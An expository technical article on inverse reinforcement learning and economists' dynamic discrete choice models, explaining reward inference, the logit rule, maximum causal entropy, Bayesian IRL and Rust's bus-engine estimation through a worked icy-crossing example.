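# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring preferences, beliefs and hazards from recorded behaviour

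## The problem of inferring preferences from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from a record of what it did. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. The reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent wants it, with harms as negative numbers. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and a computer learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. Supplying the reward works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. It works less well for most of what people do, because nobody can write the reward down. For example, Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks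 students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

Economists call this problem dynamic discrete choice (DDC) and infer preferences from sequences of choices among finitely many actions. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and conclude that the two fields started independently and arrived at much the same mathematics.

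Both fields start from a behaviour log, which lists states, the actions that agents took in them and the states that followed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers, shoppers redeeming coupons, physicians choosing treatments and expert pilots flying helicopters. None of these logs includes the reward. A hospital's records contain the patient's condition, the drug and the patient's condition a week later, but not how heavily the physician weighed the side effects against the benefit. A health economist wants to estimate that weighting. Someone else may care more about what the physician believed the drug would do, or may want to predict what physicians would prescribe if a new warning appeared on the label.

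### Inferring and copying

Copying recorded behaviour is simpler than inferring the preferences behind it. Imitation learning trains a program on pairs of states and actions until it does in each state what the recorded agent did. This doesn't require assuming that the actions were good or that the agent wanted anything. Economists make the same distinction between reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour, and structural models, which are meant to recover the preferences behind it.

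Imitating past behaviour works well as long as conditions stay the same. Rawat and Rust illustrate its limits with the Danish tax on new cars, long among the highest in the world. The rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no examples of how Danes behave under a lower one, so an imitation model has little basis for predicting what they would do. Gillingham and colleagues instead used behaviour under the high tax to estimate what Danes want from their cars, then simulated the market at other rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut carbon emissions. These simulated results depend on the estimated preferences, but an imitation model could not have produced them.

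Rawat and Rust also report a clearer example from robotics. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by imitation failed completely, but with a reward recovered from the demonstrations, the ant could develop a new gait and crawl.

Some researchers use IRL only as an indirect way to copy behaviour, and their successes are weaker evidence than they seem that IRL can infer preferences. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never find that reward. A robot that drives like its teacher may therefore have a quite different reward from the teacher's. The difference is harmless if the robot only has to drive on the teacher's roads, but it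 is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer what the teacher was afraid of.

### The Markov decision process

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a driver on a long road with few petrol stations, it is the fuel in the tank and the distance to the next station. ("Markov" means that once the state is known, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next.) The *actions* are the options available in that state, here to stop and refuel or to drive on. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A driver who continues with a nearly empty tank might reach the next station with probability 0.95 and run out of fuel with probability 0.05.

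The *reward* assigns a number to each outcome, perhaps −10 for a ten-minute stop and −200 for an evening spent waiting for a tow truck. The *discount factor*, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If β is 0.9, a reward of −10 two steps ahead counts as −8.1 now. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. If a driver stops eight times out of ten when the gauge is at a quarter, the driver's policy for stopping in that state is 0.8.

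The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onwards by acting as well as possible. Write V(s) for the value of state s, r(s, a) for the reward of taking action a there, P(s′ | s, a) for the dynamics, and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a first and acting well afterwards. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over the available actions.

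The sum runs over every possible next state s′. In words, an action is worth what it brings now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possibilities. This is Bellman's equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. A planner who knows r, P and β can solve it and read off the best policy. IRL starts from the policy and tries to get back to r. (Real people do not pick the best action every time, so practical methods put a choice model between values and actions, most often the logit rule, under which better actions are merely more likely.)

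P in the equation is ambiguous. It could mean the probabilities a driver believes when deciding whether to stop, or the actual probabilities on the road, which determine what happens afterwards.

### The icy crossing

In a smaller example, walkers come to an icy road. They can cross it in 1 minute, with a chance p of a fall that does harm D, or take a safe detour that takes 3 minutes. D is measured in minutes too, as the extra walking time a walker would accept to avoid a fall. The trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

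As a Markov decision process this has one state in which anybody decides anything, the kerb, and two actions. Crossing has the value −1 − p × D and the detour has the value −3. A walker who minimises expected cost takes the detour when 1 + p × D is more than 3, which is to say when

p × D > 2.

That inequality is all the detour reveals. Suppose a nervous walker thinks a fall is as likely as not (p = 0.5) but would shrug it off (D = 5). A frail walker thinks a fall unlikely (p = 0.01) but dreads a broken hip (D = 250). For both of them p × D is 2.5. Both take the detour every day, and their logs are identical line for line. The differences appear when something changes:

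| Situation | Nervous walker: p × D and choice | Frail walker: p × D and choice |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 2.5, detour | 2.5, detour |
| Roadworks raise the cost of the detour to 4 | 2.5, cross | 2.5, cross |
| Padded clothing halves the harm of a fall | 1.25, cross | 1.25, cross |
| A trusted sign puts the chance of a fall at 1 in 50 | 0.1, cross | 5, detour |

An imitation model trained on either log would predict the detour in every row. A model that had inferred the product p × D, but not p and D separately, would correctly predict the effects of the roadworks and the padding. The roadworks raise the threshold from 2 to 3 without changing the product, and the padding multiplies the product by a known factor. But the sign replaces one of the two values, p or D, so to predict its effect an analyst has to know how much of the 2.5 was belief and how much was dread. Recording more days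 of the same detour would not reveal this.

All of this assumes that the walkers minimise expected cost over these two items. A walker who goes the long way round to pass a bakery could have any p and any D. Concluding from the detours that the ice is dangerous also requires the avoidance assumption, which is that walkers know about the hazard, dislike it and steer away from it when they can.

### Three unknowns

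An analyst with the walkers' log therefore still lacks three separate things: the reward (here D, how bad a fall would be for this walker), the subjective dynamics (how likely the walker thinks a fall is), and the real dynamics (how likely someone who steps onto the ice is to fall).

Of these, a log gives direct evidence only of the real dynamics, and only for actions somebody took. If 1,000 other walkers crossed the ice and 20 fell, the real chance of falling is about 0.02, at least for people like them. If everybody took the detour, the log contains no evidence about what happens to people who cross.

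Assuming that the believed chance equals the real one, which economists call rational expectations, makes the arithmetic easy. With p at 0.02, a walker who takes the detour must have a D above 100. But if the same walker believes that p is 0.5, the detour implies only that D is above 4. The lower bound on how much this person minds falling changes by a factor of 25, on the same behaviour, depending on what we assume the walker believes. Conversely, if D were known from another source to be 40, the detour would imply that the walker believes the chance of a fall is above one in twenty.

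Different users need different combinations of these quantities. A council deciding whether to put up a sign needs D and the believed p, because together they determine what walkers will do once the sign corrects them. To forecast the number of ambulances, it also needs the real p. An engineer building a robot guide for the walker needs D and the real p, because the guide should act on the walker's preferences but not the walker's mistakes. A method that returns only the product of D and the believed p is not enough for the engineer and may do harm. If the nervous walker's exaggerated p is built into the guide as a strong aversion to falling, the guide will keep avoiding safe pavements. Rawat and Rust make a similar point about self-driving cars. If a reward estimated in city traffic includes features of that traffic, the car may do well in town and badly on country roads.

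### Origins

Economists were the first to face this problem, in a setting where beliefs hardly matter. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from their purchases, because theories of demand relied on utility, which nobody could measure with much certainty. His approach is now known as revealed preference. A shopper who picks apples over pears at posted prices knows what they will get from each, so the purchase is evidence only of taste.

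*When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (Kalman, 1964) applied the question to engineering. An engineer designing an autopilot normally starts with a formula that scores how well the machine steers, called a performance index, and derives the control law that scores best. Kalman started with the control law and asked for every index under which it would be the best. He answered this completely for linear machines with a single control and a quadratic index. A stable control law is optimal for some such index exactly when its return difference, a measure of how far feedback damps variations in the machine's components, is at least one in absolute value at every frequency. Some control laws fail this test, so within those limits the claim that a system is optimising something can be false.

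A year later, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied the idea to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, using published mathematical models of human operators at manual controls to compute what those operators might be optimising. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the hypothesis that operators do optimise. Obermayer and Muckler also noted that unless the permitted loss functions are limited, one can define a loss that makes any control system optimal, even an unstable one.

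In economics, the dynamic version of the problem goes back to Rust (1987), whose *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* modelled one maintenance superintendent's decisions. In machine learning, Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and, like Obermayer and Muckler, ran into the difficulty that many different rewards make any given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy then earns the same total. As a heuristic, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

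These machine-learning methods mostly left out the agent's beliefs. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) define IRL as learning the reward "given the dynamics of the system". This definition includes only one set of dynamics, so it cannot represent an agent who is mistaken about them. Economists had already noticed the problem. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly deal with this by assuming that people hold particular expectations. Manski recommended measuring expectations instead, which at the icy crossing would mean asking walkers how likely they think a fall is.

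Researchers working from recorded behaviour usually cannot ask whoever produced it what they wanted. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that infers preferences, false beliefs and biases together from actions in a simple grid world. Like human judges, the program often finds several explanations for the same few moves. Owain Evans and a co-author recount that interest in such methods grew partly because Russell had proposed IRL as a way for machines to learn human values. More recently, researchers have applied these methods to machines. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' preferences and planning flaws from their choices in games.

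## Choice models that link values to actions

Suppose the log of the icy crossing covers 1,000 mornings that look alike in the record, and that the walker took the detour on 881 of them and crossed the ice on the other 119. No model of a perfect optimiser with a settled preference can account for this. If the detour is worth more, a perfect optimiser always takes it, so the model gives every crossing a probability of 0. The probability of the whole log under a model, called the *likelihood*, is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, so a single crossing makes it zero. If crossing is worth more, a single detour has the same effect. The likelihood can be above zero only if p × D is exactly 2, so that the two routes tie, and a tie gives no reason to expect 881 detours rather than 500.

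In larger problems, even ties may not help. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, took a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They ran an earlier method that looks for a cost function under which the recorded flights beat every alternative. The method performed poorly because no flight that was optimal under any cost function had the same features as the recorded ones.

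### The logit rule

Both fields deal with this by letting the agent take worse actions sometimes, and less often the worse they are. The usual rule is the logit rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The noise scale σ has the same units as the reward. As σ approaches zero the agent almost always picks the best action, and as σ grows the choice approaches a fair lottery. With two actions only the gap between their values matters, and the agent picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−gap/σ)).

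A walker with p = 0.1, D = 40 and σ = 1 minute values crossing at −1 − 0.1 × 40 = −5 and the detour at −3. The detour is worth 2 more, so the walker takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.881.

An analyst works backwards from the log odds, log(881/119) = 2.0, which equal the gap divided by σ under the logit rule. With σ = 1, the gap is 2 minutes. The gap is also p × D − 2, so p × D = 4.

A walker who never crossed would have revealed only that p × D is more than 2. The occasional crossings make it possible to estimate p × D, because they show how close the decision was. With 1,000 mornings the estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8 to 4.2. With 30 mornings and the same proportions, the interval would run from about 2.9 to 5.1. If the log contains no crossings, there is no finite estimate, because the logit rule never gives an action a probability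 of exactly 1 and a larger p × D therefore always fits the log slightly better.

The rule also excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, which would now predict an even split between the two routes rather than 881 detours. Other ambiguities in the reward remain, as does the one between p and D. The answer also depends on the assumed σ. At σ = 2, the same log would imply that p × D is 6.

### Derivation from unobserved tastes

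Economists derive the logit rule by assuming an agent who never makes a mistake. Each morning, unrecorded factors such as the weather or a wish for some air add a small *taste shock*, ε(a), to the value of each action a. The walker sees both shocks and picks the route with the larger total. An analyst who can't see them can only give the probability of each choice.

The standard assumption is that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The proof is short. Set σ to 1, and leave out a constant that gives the shocks an average of zero, since it is the same for every action and cancels. The total for action a, which is Q(a) + ε(a), then stays below any number x with probability

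exp(−exp(Q(a) − x)).

Multiplying these probabilities together, all the totals stay below x with probability exp(−S × exp(−x)), where S is the sum of exp(Q(b)) over all the actions. For a to win with a total of about x, its own total must be about x and the others must be lower. The probability density of that event is

exp(Q(a)) × exp(−x) × exp(−S × exp(−x)).

Integrating over every possible x gives exp(Q(a))/S, which is the logit rule.

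At the crossing, the walker's preference for the ice over the detour varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 1.8 minutes. On 11.9% of mornings it shifts toward the ice by more than 2 minutes, and the walker is then right to cross.

Daniel McFadden developed this approach for one-off choices in the 1970s, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices. The extension also assumes that today's shocks carry no information about tomorrow's. A sore knee that lasts a fortnight would violate this assumption. Rawat and Rust call both assumptions restrictive and say they are made for computational reasons. Normally distributed shocks would be an equally natural choice, but they don't give a closed-form formula.

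Because the shocks are independent across actions, the rule also predicts more detours if a fence divides the detour into two identical lanes. Each lane gets its own shock, which raises the predicted share of detours from 88.1% to 93.7%, although nothing that matters to the walker has changed.

### Derivation from maximum causal entropy

Machine-learning researchers came to the same rule from *feature matching*. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes walked and falls suffered, with unknown weights. A policy that matches the recorded agent's average total of each feature, known as the *feature counts*, earns the same average reward whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues point out that many randomised policies match these counts, but usually no optimal policy does.

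To choose among those, they used the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the distribution that fits the known facts with the fewest added assumptions. The entropy of a policy in one state is H = −Σ π(a) log π(a). It is zero when the choice is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. With the fenced detour, the feature counts fix the total share of detours at 88.1% but not how the walkers divide between the lanes, so maximum entropy divides them evenly.

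The derivation treats matching as a constraint. Maximise H subject to the expected count of each feature being equal to the observed count, and attach a multiplier θ to each of these constraints, as is usual in constrained optimisation. The quantity to maximise becomes the entropy plus the expected total of θ times the features, minus a constant. The multipliers now do exactly what reward weights do. For a single decision, let Q(a) be the weighted sum of the features of action a. The problem is to choose the probabilities π(a) that maximise

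Σ π(a) Q(a) − Σ π(a) log π(a),

subject to their adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero gives Q(a) − log π(a) − 1 − η = 0, where η is the multiplier that makes the probabilities add up. Hence π(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)), which is the logit rule with σ = 1. Paying the agent σ for each unit of entropy, rather than 1, gives the general rule.

In the crossing example, a walker who always takes the detour scores −3. One who takes it 88.1% of the time has an average reward of −3.24 and an entropy of 0.37, which add up to −2.87, the highest score of any mixture.

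*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled sequences of decisions by maximising the entropy of whole histories, including states as well as actions. This causes no problem on a road network, where each turn has a known result. When results are uncertain, however, it treats the environment's randomness as if the agent had some control over it. The 2010 paper instead maximised *causal entropy*, which adds up only the randomness of each action given what the agent knew at the time.

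The error can be large. At the crossing, the detour has a reward of −3, crossing safely has a reward of −1, and crossing and falling has a reward of −41. The whole-history formula weights each history by exp(reward) times the chance of its outcome, which gives about 0.050, 0.331 and practically zero. It thus predicts that the walker will cross on 87% of mornings and almost never fall. No value of D lifts the predicted share of detours above 13.1%, because a worse fall reduces only the weight of the falling history, not that of the safe crossing. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. The whole-history model treats the agent as able to choose the good outcome for a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.7 units of reward, and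 so may predict that the agent will gamble. This flaw makes the model unsuitable for inferring hazards from avoidance.

### The soft Bellman equations

A logit agent who looks ahead has to put a value on arriving in a state where it will again choose by the logit rule. The two derivations give the same answer:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. They differ from the ordinary ones only in that V(s) is a smooth approximation of the largest Q(s, a) instead of the exact maximum. This soft value is at least the largest Q and exceeds it by at most σ times the logarithm of the number of actions, so it converges to the largest Q as σ goes to zero.

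In the economists' model, V(s) is the value the agent expects from the best option before seeing the shocks. The formula for the probability that all the totals are below x shows that the largest total also has a Gumbel distribution. Its mean is log S when σ = 1 and the shocks average zero. In the entropy model, V(s) is the highest achievable sum of value and entropy bonus, and substituting the logit policy into that sum also gives log S.

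Kang proves this. The soft Bellman equations have exactly one solution, because each round of substituting V into Q and Q into V multiplies any error by at most β. Agents of the two kinds with the same r, P, β and σ therefore have the same values and policy. They generate logs with the same probabilities, so no amount of data on states, actions and next states can show which kind of agent produced it.

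### What the randomness stands for

The two models nevertheless make different assumptions about people. An economist treats the 119 crossings as correct decisions made for reasons outside the record. Rust assumed that the bus superintendent followed an optimal rule that depended on observed and unobserved variables, so a surprisingly early engine replacement is a sign that the superintendent knew something the analyst didn't. On this account, the 0.37 of entropy at the crossing is the average value, in minutes, of the unrecorded reasons behind the walker's choices.

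Machine-learning researchers explain the randomness in these models in different ways. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, among all forecasts that use only the dynamics and the feature counts, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest worst-case error, as measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. On this reading, the randomness reflects the forecaster's ignorance and implies nothing about the agent. The usual formula, however, rewards the agent for randomising, and Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible answer, due to Matejka and McKay, in which the entropy term represents the effort of learning about the options, but it covers only one-off choices. Gleave and Toyer more simply treat deviations from optimal behaviour as random mistakes.

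The disagreement affects whether a council should fence off the ice, which would force everyone to take the detour. If the crossings were mistakes, the fence raises the walker's average reward from −3.24 to −3, a gain of about a quarter of a minute a day. If the walker had good reasons to cross on those mornings, the fence lowers the average from −2.87 to −3, a loss of about an eighth of a minute. The log, the fitted reward and the predicted behaviour are identical in the two cases, so an analyst needs evidence from outside the log to tell them apart, such as whether walkers say they regret crossing.

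In the helicopter experiment, the experimenters had added the noise themselves, so discarding it was clearly right. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a cost function by maximum causal entropy and then computed the best controller for it. Judged by the original cost function, that controller flew at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better.

### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first in machine learning to use a logit likelihood for this problem. They used it to find a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best reward. The analyst starts with a *prior*, the probability of each candidate reward before seeing the log, multiplies it by the likelihood of the log under that reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

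Suppose p is 0.1, σ is 1, and D is 10, 40 or 100 with equal prior probability. After ten detours in ten mornings, the analyst should give D = 100 a probability of 78% and D = 40 a probability of 22%. If the log instead has nine detours and one crossing, D = 40 gets 99%, because a walker with D = 100 would cross only about once in 3,000 mornings. When the log has no crossings, the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, but the prior keeps the answer among the values that the analyst thought possible. The answer then depends heavily on the prior. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir showed that the heuristic in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which seeks the sharpest separation from the alternatives, amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most states.

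The second respect concerns the values inside the rule. Bayesian IRL puts the ordinary optimal Q into the logit formula, computed as if the agent would act perfectly from the next step on. It treats deviations as errors that the agent doesn't plan for. This makes a difference only when there is more than one decision. Suppose the walker first comes to a fork, where one branch leads to the kerb and the other to a footbridge that takes 3 minutes and offers no further choice. Both branches have an ordinary value of −3, so Bayesian IRL predicts an even split. The soft value of the kerb is −2.87, and the soft model predicts that 53% of walkers go there, because having the ice as an option has value on days when the shocks favour it.

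Rawat and Rust criticise Bayesian IRL for giving a route with fewer branches more probability than an equally good route with more branches, which they call label bias. Whether this is a fault depends on what the randomness in the model represents. If crossing is a mistake, the extra option at the kerb makes that route worse. Walkers who foresaw their own mistakes would value the kerb at −3.24, and only 44% of them would go that way.

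The choice between these rules has made little difference to prediction on real routes. Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 model on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hussain's course slides on that paper, gives the share of each held-out route that the prediction matched as 78.8% for maximum entropy, 77.3% for a model in the style of Bayesian IRL and 75.3% for a method that required the recorded routes to beat all others by a margin. The methods have differed more in computation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments, whereas methods based on maximum causal entropy had scaled to simulated robots with many joints.

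### Fitting the reward to a log

To fit a reward by maximum causal entropy, an analyst starts with a guess at the weights and repeats four steps:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equations for the values under the current weights.
2. Compute the policy from the values by the logit rule.
3. Run the policy forward through the dynamics to get the expected feature counts, and compare them with the observed ones.
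4. Raise the weight of any feature that the log contains more of than the model predicts, and lower the weight of any feature that it contains less of.

The table shows this loop applied to the log of 1,000 mornings, with p = 0.1, σ = 1 and walking time fixed at −1 per minute, so only D is unknown. The feature is the expected number of falls, which is a tenth of the number of crossings. The analyst starts from D = 0 and adds 0.4 to D for every fall the model predicts beyond the observed 11.9.

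| Round | D | Predicted crossings | Predicted falls | Excess over 11.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 881 | 88.1 | 76.2 |
| 2 | 30.5 | 260 | 26.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 36.1 | 167 | 16.7 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 142 | 14.2 | 2.3 |
| Limit | 40.0 | 119 | 11.9 | 0 |

The update in step 4 looks like a rule of thumb, but it is the steepest way up the likelihood. For a single decision with σ = 1, the log-likelihood of choosing a is Q(a) − log Σ exp(Q(b)), where Q(a) is the sum of each weight θ times the corresponding feature f(a). Its derivative with respect to one weight is

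f(a) − Σ π(b) f(b),

the feature of the action taken minus the average that the model expected. Averaged over the log, this is the observed count minus the expected count. (D enters the reward with a minus sign, which is why too many predicted falls push it up.)

For sequences of decisions, the gradient of the log-likelihood is again the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, even though each weight also affects every later value. The log-likelihood of each step is Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) includes the average soft value of the next state, and the following step subtracts the soft value of the state that actually came next, so these terms cancel over a long enough log. Without discounting, this leaves the total reward along the path minus the soft value of the starting state. The derivatives of these two terms are the observed and expected feature counts for the whole path, so the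 likelihood peaks where the counts match.

Economists know the same procedure as Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, which solves for the values in an inner loop and maximizes the likelihood in an outer one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami et al., 2021) showed that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL, with the same policy and the same gradient. The likelihood version also works with rewards that are not weighted sums, such as neural networks. Gleave and Toyer note that the entropy argument no longer justifies the result in that case, though the method still seems to do well in practice.

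On a finite log the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose the 119 crossings led to 15 falls instead of the expected 11.9. An analyst who matches the observed falls will look for a walker who crosses on 150 mornings, and will find D = 37.3. Maximising the likelihood still gives D = 40, because the likelihood depends only on the choices. The extra falls were bad luck, but they lead the first analyst to conclude that the walker minds falling less. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two methods agree exactly with unlimited data, and on any log if the dynamics are deterministic. Otherwise they differ by a term that averages zero but is rarely zero in a given log. That term can also give the likelihood several local maxima, so a search may stop at the wrong one, whereas the matching problem has no false local optima.

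Either way, the first step of the loop solves the whole decision problem again in every round. This takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and both fields have developed estimators that avoid it. P must also be known before the loop can start. The table gave p as 0.1, but an analyst who has only a log must first find its value.

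## Estimating the dynamics first, or doing without them

In each row of a behaviour log, the action is evidence about the agent, and the state that followed is evidence about the environment. The likelihood of the log splits in the same way:

L = Π π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a),

where the product runs over every row. With p = 0.1, a morning on which the walker crosses the ice and falls contributes 0.119 × 0.1. A safe crossing contributes 0.119 × 0.9, and a detour contributes 0.881 × 1.

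Rust derived this factorisation by assuming *conditional independence*, meaning that unrecorded taste shocks affect the next state only through the action. The assumption fails at the crossing if some walkers wear spiked soles that the log doesn't record. Those walkers cross more often and fall less often, so the fall rate among people who crossed would understate the risk to everyone else.

Taking logarithms gives two sums, one over choices and one over transitions. These would be separate problems if the dynamics appeared only in the second. But agents also use some P to work out what each action is worth, so the choice probabilities depend on dynamics too, and strictly the P that belongs there is the agent's subjective dynamics. The two-stage method ignores this distinction:

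1. Estimate P from the transitions alone. With few states this is just counting how often action a in state s led to each s′.
2. Hold that P fixed and find the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely.

The second stage assumes rational expectations, because it treats the real dynamics as the agent's beliefs. If the walkers believe that p is 0.5 when it is really 0.1, the method returns a D of 40 instead of 8. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the predicted share of crossings is 11.9% either way.

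### Rust's bus engines

The standard example of the two-stage method is Rust's study of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company. Each month Zurcher decided whether to keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine too early wastes money, and waiting too long risks a breakdown.

Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records and monthly odometer readings for 162 buses, from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust fitted the model to the 104 newest buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly observations, including only 60 replacements. Across the whole fleet, mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000, far too widely for a fixed mileage limit to explain.

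For the first stage, Rust divided mileage since the last replacement into 90 bins of 5,000 miles and counted how many bins buses moved up in a month. They stayed in the same bin 34.9% of the time, moved up one bin 63.9% of the time and two bins 1.2% of the time. The first two figures have standard errors of about half a percentage point. Mileage resets to zero after a replacement. Rust assumed that one month's mileage doesn't help to predict the next month's. The raw odometer readings contradicted this, but the dependence between months was not significant at the 1% level once the data were binned.

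The second stage needs a reward. Replacing an engine costs R, and running a bus costs an extra c per month for every bin of mileage on its engine. With σ set to 1, the values for a bus in bin x are

Q(x, keep) = −c × x + β × Σ P(j) V(x + j)

Q(x, replace) = −R + β × Σ P(j) V(j),

where j is the number of bins that the bus moves up in a month and V is the soft value from the soft Bellman equations. The *nested fixed point algorithm* searches for the R and c that make Zurcher's choices most likely. For each trial pair, its inner loop solves the equations for V in all 90 bins. The solution is the "fixed point", because substituting it back into the equations leaves it unchanged.

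The inner loop took about a minute on Rust's IBM PC, and each evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took about four minutes. Rust then re-estimated all the parameters together, including the mileage probabilities, and got nearly the same estimates.

With β at 0.9999, Rust estimated R at 9.76 and c at 0.0026. The choices alone don't determine the unit's dollar value, so Rust used Zurcher's figures for parts and labour, which put an average replacement at $8,062. One unit is therefore about $826, and each additional 5,000 miles adds about $2.17 a month to the cost of running a bus. At 200,000 miles, a bus costs about $87 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

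The estimates also explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average than those of the 1975 buses, even though each replacement cost about 25% more. In separate fits, the newer buses' monthly running costs rise by about $3.91 per bin, against $1.71 for the 1975 buses.

These figures depend on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to look. Rust also fitted a model with β = 0, in which Zurcher replaces an engine only when this month's running cost outweighs the whole cost of replacement. Running costs then have to rise very steeply to explain any replacements at all, and the same arithmetic gives about $78 a month per bin, 36 times the forward-looking estimate. The forward-looking model fits the log better, though the fits differ less than that ratio suggests. Its log-likelihood is −6,055, against −6,062 for the β = 0 model, and a gap that large would arise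 by chance in about one sample in 3,000 if Zurcher were short-sighted.

Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis and found a rounding error in the original treatment of mileage that put the bus in the wrong bin after each replacement, misclassifying 60 monthly movements. Correcting it raised the share of months in which a bus stayed in its bin from 34.9% to 35.6%, but the cost estimates hardly changed and the short-sighted model still failed. The small first-stage error did little harm here because the dynamics are so simple. The shape of the cost curve is less certain, because Rust tried straight-line, square-root and several other curves, and a statistical test could reject none of them.

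The study could not estimate how much Zurcher minded breakdowns. Running cost in the model combines ordinary maintenance with the chance of a breakdown times its cost, including towing, repairs and lost goodwill among passengers. Rust had no data on breakdowns or maintenance spending, so he could estimate only the total. Zurcher may have thought breakdowns were common but cheap, or rare but very costly, and both beliefs could give the same total, just as the nervous and frail walkers had the same p × D. The model can predict what Zurcher would do if rebuilt engines became cheaper, but not how he would respond to an engine that fails half as often, because nobody knows how much of the $2.17 is due to breakdowns.

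Rational expectations is a mild assumption for mileage. Zurcher had worked in bus maintenance there for over 20 years and, as Rust argues, had plenty of time to learn. Rust did not have to assume that Zurcher was right about breakdowns, because the estimated running cost includes the effect of any mistaken belief about them.

### The Hotz–Miller estimator

Ninety bins are easy to handle, but a state with ten variables of 20 values each has about ten trillion combinations. The nested fixed point algorithm computes a value for each combination every time it tries a new reward. In 1993 the economists V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this computation.

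Since log odds give differences in value under the logit rule, the frequencies in the log already reveal how the agent compared the actions, with all their future consequences included. Hotz and Miller's estimator also uses those frequencies to value the future, by supposing that the agent will go on choosing as it did in the log. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ, and σ = 1, then

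Q(s, a) = θ · h(s, a) + g(s, a).

Here h(s, a) is the expected discounted total of each feature from taking action a now and behaving as in the log afterwards. For Zurcher it has two entries, the number of engines replaced and the accumulated monthly mileage. The other term, g(s, a), is the expected discounted total of future taste shocks. It is not zero, because agents tend to take an action when the shocks favour it. When an agent takes an action that it chooses with probability π, the average shock to that action is −log π. At the crossing this is 2.13 minutes on mornings when the walker crosses and 0.13 on the others. The average over all mornings is 0.37, the entropy calculated earlier.

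Neither h nor g depends on θ, so an analyst can estimate P and the choice frequencies by counting, solve the linear equations for h and g once, and then fit θ as in an ordinary one-off choice problem. According to Rawat and Rust, this requires solving one linear system for each feature and one more for the shocks, no matter how many rewards the search then tries.

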